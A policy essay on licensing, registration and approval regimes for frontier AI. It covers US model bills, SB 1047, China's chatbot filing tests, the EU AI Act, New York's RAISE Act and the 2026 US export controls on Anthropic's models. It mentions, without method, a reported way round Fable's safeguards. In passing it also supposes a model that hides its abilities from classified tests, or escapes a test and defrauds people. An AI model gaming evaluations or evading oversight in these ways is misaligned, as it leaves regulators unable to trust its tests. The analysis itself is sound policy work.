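The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group in Washington, wrote the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a federal bill for members of Congress to adopt in whole or in part. The bill would have required permits for advanced AI, with a dedicated government office to run the system. It sorted AI systems into levels of concern so that most software would avoid the strictest rules.

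Under the bill, the government would monitor the specialised hardware used for AI, which would help it find developers who had not applied for a permit. It would have emergency powers to deal with a dangerous system. The bill would also change civil liability to make it easier for people who were harmed to recover damages.

Under the revised version, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), officials would still issue the permit, but they would base it on independent private audits and leave much of the technical work to the auditors. This partly answered the complaint that the government lacked expertise, but it made the auditors' independence more important.

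The Center's summaries of the two bills list permits, hardware monitoring, liability, the new office and emergency powers among their main policies, but do not mention a deposit or compulsory insurance.

Congress did not adopt the Center's bill, and the group shut down in 2025 after running short of money.

### The arguments over licensing

Critics quickly accused licensing's supporters of protecting large companies. In June 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a licence would concentrate the market in a few firms, and that a single flaw could affect everyone if they all relied on the same few models. They also doubted that governments could enforce a licence for long, because the cost of training a model with given abilities was falling fast.

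Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, replied to *Frontier AI Regulation* the following month. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argued that strict licensing would give governments and a few companies full use of the strongest models and leave everyone else with restricted versions. He thought this imbalance of power could be more dangerous than wide access.

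Supporters replied that a high threshold would exempt small companies. Training a frontier model already cost so much that the price of a licence was unlikely to be what kept a start-up out. But this reply weakens as computing gets cheaper, because more companies cross a fixed threshold, including some that cannot afford a compliance department.

Ball accepted that regulated companies often shape regulation in their favour, but noted that technology firms had rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worried more about lobbying by doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose work AI might replace. If a single agency controlled frontier AI, these groups would know whom to lobby. They might, for example, persuade the agency to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competed with their work.

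OpenAI's later conduct also casts some doubt on the charge of regulatory capture. In 2024 the company opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers, and the next year Altman opposed requiring government approval before models are released. If OpenAI had wanted licensing to keep out rivals, it would have had reason to keep asking for it. But it might have welcomed a federal licence that it helped to design and still opposed a state law written by others.

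Another objection was that officials did not know enough to license models. Neel Guha and colleagues argued in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that an authority cannot run a sound licensing scheme without agreed ways to tell which models are safe. Smith, who favoured licensing, agreed that the science of testing was at an early stage and that leading developers still found new abilities in their models after release, but he argued that the government could build the expertise. The Department of Energy had national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets, and the Department of Commerce already handled controls on chip exports.

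Ball doubted that Congress would pay for it. The bureau enforcing those export controls had bipartisan support but too little funding and outdated computer systems. But he acknowledged that the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that study advanced models, had hired capable experts, so his evidence is stronger on funding than on recruitment.

The disagreement over open models was harder to settle. Users can often remove an open model's safeguards with little computing power, and the developer cannot monitor those users. A licence that required monitoring, as Smith proposed, would therefore rule out open release. Supporters of prior approval answered that officials have more reason to examine an open model before its release because the developer cannot undo the release.

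Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably still outweighed the added risk, but that this could change as models improved. He also warned that relying on lawsuits might be no better for open models. Because a developer can always do more to prevent misuse of a closed model, a court might find that publishing the weights was itself careless and hold the developer liable however careful it had otherwise been.

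### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed, did not require a licence, but it would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and legislators later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

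The same month, OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model that improved its answers by working on them for longer. The threshold did not count this computation, which took place after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but that the bill almost certainly did not cover it.

The operations would also be hard to count. Developers often restart a training run after a failure, and it is unclear whether the lost work should count. It is also unclear how to treat computation that generates training data, or a model that continues learning after release. If two states answered these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

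Regulators might instead apply the rules to any model that proved dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the rules. They suggested regulating companies by how much they spend. In their example, the rules would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or planned to in the current one.

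Ball and Ramakrishnan thought regulating frontier AI was closer to regulating banks than to approving drugs. An agency can approve a drug as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but regulators supervise a bank as a whole institution because bad management can make it dangerous overnight. They thought frontier AI was closer to banking because developers keep changing their models, and because a disloyal employee or poor protection of research secrets could cause harm whichever model was involved.

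Under this approach, a company could report regularly on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and on its tests and precautions. Officials would not have to decide when an updated model counted as a new one. The proposal left open how strict the rules should be, with options ranging from disclosure to the site licences and constant inspections that nuclear operators face.

A company might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that such a trick would be obvious. The other main objection is that dangerous abilities might spread to companies below the threshold. A firm spending $900 million would escape Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule whatever its models could do. They argued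 that the largest developers would still need special rules, but admitted that they had no good solution for the rest.

California combined the two approaches in September 2025. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses a compute threshold to identify frontier developers and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the states that developers should have to implement and publish safety frameworks, even as the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

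### Private certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball proposed a voluntary alternative to a government licence. A public commission would license private organisations to set safety standards and check whether developers met them. A developer could choose one of these organisations, undergo a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue it for harm from other people's misuse of its models.

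Despite this protection, a developer could be sued if its own model escaped from a test and defrauded people, or if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also lose the protection if the private organisation withdrew its certificate.

Ball compared AI to the telephone and electricity. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the phone company, and he thought it equally unreasonable to hold a developer responsible for everything customers did with a general-purpose model. He also thought lawsuits were a poor way to set standards, since judges and juries without technical knowledge would set them one case at a time.

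Ball wanted several private organisations to compete, so that they would look for cheaper and better ways to check safety. One danger is that developers would choose the most lenient organisation. Ball proposed letting the commission withdraw that organisation's licence, which would end the protection from lawsuits for all its clients. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a careless auditor, because a disaster caused by another client after a lax audit could expose it to lawsuits too. However, the commission might hesitate to withdraw the licence of an organisation that certified most of the industry.

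The scheme would also leave some victims without compensation. If a criminal used a certified model to steal from thousands of people and then spent the money, the criminal could not pay damages, and the victims could not sue the developer, which might have been able to pay. Ball suggested that legislators could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those with property damage below $500 million. Developers would then remain liable for the largest disasters, which they are least likely to be able to pay for, but his plan did not require them to hold insurance or lodge a deposit.

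Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, supported a similar California bill, SB 813. The bill did not pass in 2025, but legislators returned to the idea of licensed private verifiers in 2026.

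## Approval and registration rules in China, the European Union and New York

China began requiring public chatbots to pass a government review in August 2023, while American legislators were still drafting licensing proposals. The European Union and New York State chose weaker controls. Developers of frontier models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and large developers must register in New York, but they do not have to wait for permission. Unlike New York's regulator, the Commission can restrict a model once it is on sale.

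### China's filing system

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The measures apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost any public chatbot.

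In China, a provider cannot open its chatbot to the public until the regulator accepts its filing, so the procedure works as prior approval. Chinese law does not let ministries create licences through their own rules, and the measures call the procedure a filing, a word that Chinese officials also use for simple notifications.

A company with a new chatbot goes through four steps.

1. It tests its training data and the chatbot's answers, or hires another firm to do so, and writes an assessment report.
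2. It sends the report to the regulator's provincial office with its user agreement, its instructions to the people who label data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and put their own questions to the chatbot. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the national regulator, which makes the final decision.
4. The regulator adds the service to a public list, and the company must display its filing number.

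The details of the test come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, of which eight concern breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image, and nine concern discrimination. The others include commercial misconduct, violations of privacy and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

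The company needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions. It asks the chatbot 1,000 of those questions, and at least 900 of the answers must be acceptable. It also asks 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 285. Because a chatbot that refused everything would pass that part, the company also asks 300 harmless questions, many on delicate subjects such as Chinese history and politics. The chatbot may refuse no more than 15 of these.

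The document also asks providers to watch for longer-term dangers, including AI that deceives people or helps them make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these.

Much of the test therefore concerns what a chatbot may say, which makes it the closest thing today to press licensing. Chinese officials judge a chatbot's content much as English licensers judged a book's, but they must rely on samples because a chatbot can produce an unlimited number of texts. They also hold the provider responsible for what the chatbot says later. If it produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

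Castro argued in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that AI models resemble publishing, and that technical decisions become political once developers need the government's permission to release a model. China's system is weak evidence for the second claim because its government intended from the start to control political content. An approval test limited to help with biological weapons, for example, would give officials less room to make political decisions, though they could still misuse a power to delay releases.

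The measures set no deadline for accepting a chatbot and provide no appeal against a refusal. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023, only 16 days after the measures took effect. But Baidu had been testing its chatbot with selected users since March. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials had visited the office of an AI company in Hangzhou to test its model. The model failed the first time, and the staff, who were not sure why, asked other companies what to change. It passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months.

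The regulator counted 302 accepted services at the end of 2024, and the total had passed 600 by November 2025. China sets no maximum, unlike England, which allowed only twenty printers. However, the list includes many ordinary products as well as frontier models, and the regulator does not publish how many applicants it rejected or how many gave up.

That gap also makes it hard to measure the effect on small firms. A company needs the same 10,000 keywords and 2,000 questions whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million, so the requirement is a greater burden on a small one. Businesses that build a product on somebody else's accepted model can use a simpler local registration, and 105 had done so by the end of 2024. This makes market entry easier for them but also steers them towards models from companies that have already passed.

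The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without filing. The measures do not mention open weights. A developer that only publishes a model's weights is not clearly providing a service, although a company that uses them to run a public chatbot in China has to file. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes weights that people abroad can download and run without the filters it applies to its chatbot in China. Rules aimed mainly at domestic public opinion can leave such releases unrestricted, but that would not work if the aim were to prevent the misuse of dangerous models.

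### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Because developers plan large training runs well in advance, the duty can arise before training has finished.

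The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter rules apply. The Commission can also apply them to a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. Either decision determines which duties apply, and the developer can release the model without a licence.

The duties are to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. They have applied to new models since August 2025, while developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. The Act mostly excludes pre-release research and models that a company uses only for internal work that does not affect its customers or other people's rights.

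A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Companies that follow the code's safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The office can ask questions, but companies do not need its approval to release the model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the decision in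 the EU's courts, but a challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

The Commission can keep a model off the market, but it has to start the case and justify its decision. If it does nothing, the developer can sell the model, whereas under prior approval the developer would have to wait. The drawback is that people may already be using the model, or have downloaded its weights, by the time the Commission acts.

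The Commission does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn a frontier model in the first two months, though it may have requested documents without announcing it. An order to restrict or withdraw a model can work against a company that runs the model on its own servers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes.

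### Registration in New York

Under New York's RAISE Act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The rule covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue, including that of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. It applies wherever the company has its headquarters.

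The contents of the statement are much closer to the English café's registration, although the wording resembles a licence. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a company must give its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes or the model gets a new owner. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

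The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It can decide what the form asks for, so it could presumably treat an incomplete statement as missing. But the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives it no power to reject a company for having a dangerous model or incompetent staff.

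The Act's safety rules work in the same way. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The regulator does not approve the plan, but the state's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks it, which gives developers a reason to promise less. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the plans. This review may embarrass a company whose plan is weak.

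New York's rules cover more of a company's internal work than China's do. The duty to register applies to developing a model as well as releasing it, and registered companies must send DIGIT summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. These are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Publishing weights counts as deployment, so a developer must publish a report on an open model no later than its release.

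Frontier developers with lower revenue do not have to register, but they must publish basic reports and tell DIGIT about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act's main penalties apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, a smaller one would face for failing to report. California and Illinois have similar laws, but without New York's combination of registration and fees. California allows 15 days for incident reports, and Illinois requires independent audits.

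Registration under New York's RAISE Act opened on 10 November 2026, and companies must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit a week after registration opened. The regulator is new, and its deputy director, a technology lawyer, was appointed only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The federal government opposes such state laws and may try to override them.

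A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus the payments it owes. The daily penalty comes to $365,000 a year, or 0.07 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The Attorney General may be able to seek more, since the Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and $3 million for each later one. The Act does not mention closing down unregistered companies. The state has said it may act against them, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

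### Why New York's fee is not an entry deposit

Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (December 2025) described New York's charge as an assessment fee that developers would pay to register. The fee covers the cost of running the scheme, which the state divides among the large developers in "pro rata shares".

The Act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. The Department of Financial Services already charges insurers proportional shares, and the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack bases these on the premiums each insurer collects. DIGIT might base AI companies' shares on revenue, or divide the bill equally.

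The total is likely to be small. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budgeted $10.4 million to implement the Act. If eight companies shared that sum equally, each would pay $1.3 million, which is 0.26 per cent of revenue for a company that earned $500 million and 0.0065 per cent for one that earned $20 billion. Each additional company would reduce what the others pay, so incumbents have a small reason to want newcomers to register.

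New York spends the fee on staff and computers, so a company can't recover it by behaving well, as it could with an entry deposit. A careful company and a reckless one of the same size would pay the same amount. Victims have no claim on the money either. A fee can also slightly worsen the judgment-proof problem. If Shavell's firm with assets of 10 pays a fee of 1, it has 9 left to lose. The precaution that cost 1 would then save it 0.225 in expected payments instead of 0.25.

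Under the final Act, the Attorney General can seek penalties for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow safety plans. The Act gives victims no new right to sue, though they can still bring claims under other laws, and New York does not require developers to show that they could pay those claims. Bloomberg Law had reported broader liability, covering cyberattacks and other destructive events that developers' systems made possible.

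None of the three systems requires a deposit, as the answers to the six questions show:

| Question | China | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what must pass? | A public AI service that could influence opinion | No licence; developers notify the Commission of models above 10^25 operations | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
| When? | Before public launch | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years |
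| Who decides? | Provincial, then national, internet regulators | The Commission can intervene after notification | DIGIT receives the statement but has no general power to refuse |
| What is the standard? | Security tests, largely of content | No entry test; serious risk can justify restrictions | A complete, truthful statement and payment |
| What appeal is there? | None in the measures | EU courts | A hearing before daily penalties |
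| What does entry cost? | Testing, staff and often months of waiting | No entry fee; testing and compliance staff | A share of the regulator's costs, plus compliance staff |

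## Case-by-case federal approval in the United States, 2026

In June 2026 the US government held up models from two leading AI companies, although Congress had passed no law requiring developers to get approval before a release. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences before foreigners could use two of its models, and Anthropic switched them off for everybody. Two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to limit its next launch at first to a short list of customers. Both companies negotiated with officials, who had published no criteria, and within three weeks were free to release their models.

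### From Mythos Preview to the executive order

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of companies and institutions because it thought wider access too risky. Knowing about a flaw helps a system's owner fix it, but it also helps an attacker break in.

For weeks afterwards, people in Washington discussed an "FDA for AI", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. The phrase suggested an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A draft executive order in May was milder, but would still have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to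 BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and President Trump rejected the draft.

The administration was divided over how far to go, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), which based its account of the bargaining on an unnamed source. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who remained influential, got the period cut to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it to be compulsory. Ryan Baasch, an economic official, pushed for a clause ruling out licensing.

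Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing new models. The agencies had to design classified tests of models' cyber abilities and choose the level at which a model became a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had reached that level.

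A developer could ask whether its model was covered and, if it was, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model before the public does. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had two weeks, the public would wait 44 days.

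The order relies on a model's tested ability, whereas the European Union and New York use compute thresholds. Tested ability is closer to the danger that officials care about, but a developer cannot run a classified test itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered model. It also warned that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks.

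Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing in section 3 authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This promise applied only to section 3, and section 5 preserved every power that agencies already had by law. Section 5 also stopped anyone from using the order to claim rights against the government in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

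### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that stopped it from answering certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went to a smaller group of users, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The US government had seen Fable before its launch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that American officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards.

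Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reportedly warned the government of a way round them. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

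Export officials call this an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses it to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule, and the government does not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concerned specific buyers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national. The public learned its exact terms only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

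The letter also covered foreigners living in the United States, because American law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, giving it to a Canadian engineer in Seattle who is not a permanent resident counts as exporting it to Canada. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Businesses that had built Fable into their own software had to move to another model.

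### How Anthropic got its models back

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide.

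That day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, allowing it to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 American institutions on the list, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick had kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the security concerns.

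Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not tell from that word what it would need to do to have similar controls lifted.

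### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it first gave access to what *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called a small group of trusted partners, and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and that it did not think such a process should become the normal way to release models. It assessed the strongest version of GPT-5.6 as below the highest level of cyber danger in its safety policy.

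The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day. No published order had prevented an earlier release. Anthropic would have risked prosecution if it had given a foreigner access without a licence. OpenAI had received only a request, though it treated the government's agreement as necessary.

Critics from different parts of the political spectrum call the combination "de facto licensing", meaning that developers wait for permission that no law openly requires. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation on the day of OpenAI's restricted launch, recalls its author's argument, made when Trump signed the executive order, that the order's voluntary testing programme was really compulsory approval, and says that events have since borne this out. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created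 a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI cannot have ignored what had just happened to Anthropic.

The government's own account supports them. Sacks said officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in Fable or withdraw the model, and imposed the export controls only after the company refused. A developer that received a later request had reason to expect the same treatment if it refused. OpenAI instead said it complied because it thought cooperation was the quickest way to a general release. Both reasons may have influenced OpenAI. Two cases in one month do not establish that every developer now needs permission.

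### The length of the delays

The delays were short by the standards of other approval systems, but most customers had no access while they lasted:

| Model | Dates in 2026 | Days | Customers allowed to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | 19 | None |
| Mythos 5 | 12 to 26 June | 14 | None |
| Mythos 5 | 26 to 30 June | 4 | More than 100 listed American institutions |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | 13 | A small group of partners, which OpenAI widened just before the public launch |

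Anthropic took Fable down after it had been available for a little over three days, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*. The figures leave out any time the companies spent negotiating before announcing a launch, so the full delay may have been longer.

By comparison, the FDA takes about a year to review a typical new drug. But a drug applicant knows which studies it must submit, and its drug is not yet on sale. Anthropic lost a product that customers were already using, with no date for its return.

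### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation requiring a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Act governs exports, so whether it applies to the use of a model over the internet depends largely on whether the user receives an export.

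A Fable customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and receives an answer, but the model's weights never leave those computers. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), points out that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the department already had that power.

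The government could reply that access lets a competitor copy the model's abilities. A foreign laboratory can reproduce some of them by sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of this practice, called distillation. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation with the reconstruction of software. Programmers write source code, which a computer then runs in a form called object code. A skilled person can work back from object code to source code, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. If the possibility of laborious copying does not bring object code under the rule, it is hard to see why it should bring in a model's answers.

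In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more willing to accept the government's authority, calling it plausible. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and he thought some of a model's answers might qualify, such as those that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. On this theory, the government could justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards failed to block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did. The letter also fit the theory poorly, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

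Controls on the weights would have been easier to defend, since the weights are the technology itself. But they would have affected only people who could obtain the weights, such as Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein noted that those employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The letter was also weak because it was so broad, using a regulation about military intelligence in listed countries to cut off even users such as a hospital in Canada. Mayer Brown accepted that public reports about the models' abilities gave the department some factual basis to fear misuse by foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. The four House members also asked whether the department had followed the consultation procedure in the 2018 Act before treating the models as an emerging technology.

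No court answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An order that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a judge rules on it, and the department can still make the same argument about another model.

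The department had less sweeping options. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could publish a temporary control describing the abilities that concerned it, which would apply to all developers and make the limit clear. Sanctions law was a weaker alternative, because Congress has exempted "informational materials" from sanctions and a model's answers may qualify.

### The security case and its critics

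The government mainly argued that it had to act quickly. If a publicly available model can help people break into computer systems, the danger would remain during months of consultation. Sacks called the reported weakness grave and described the export controls as a reluctant last resort. The Commerce Department said afterwards that it had needed only two weeks to protect the country while keeping American AI in the lead. For other developers, the administration could point to a voluntary scheme that limited the government's access to 30 days.

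Anthropic replied that the reported weakness was narrow and that it had seen no harmful result. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could match what the demonstration had produced. It warned that applying this standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases, because no company can make its safeguards perfect. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which side was right about the danger. Christakis wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect either a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response.

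Critics also suspected favouritism. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed. When the export controls followed, the defence secretary celebrated them, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon on 28 August. That case concerned a different department and law, so it is weak evidence about Lutnick's motives. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were worried about more than one company, though they made a request to OpenAI and threatened Anthropic with prosecution.

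Whatever the motives in this case, favouritism is a danger because officials could decide who received a model early, change the list at will and give no reasons. The Center for American Progress warned that an administration could secretly give one political party access before an election and refuse it to the other. Nobody has reported that happening. The Center also conceded that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar.

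The order also hurt people who were using the models for defence. Axios reported that losing the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities, and European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that, over time, overly strict controls lead foreign buyers to choose other suppliers, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop their own.

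Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein likewise wanted Congress to set standards and a procedure. Members of Congress have since introduced bills on the subject.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary review scheme, and reportedly did so early that month. The administration did not publish it, and several senators wrote to ask for details. The scheme was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. It was also unclear who had seen the scheme and whether a developer in it could still share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two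 should not count as independent assessments.

The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to hide an ability, and the questions might help attackers. But it could publish the deadlines, the grounds for restricting a model and any right of appeal without revealing the tests. The English Parliament printed the 1662 Act that imposed book licensing, so an author could find out who licensed which books.

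On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. An auditor's report could give officials better evidence about a model than they had in June, but the accord does not change the Commerce Department's claim to control access.

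## Bills and company proposals since June 2026

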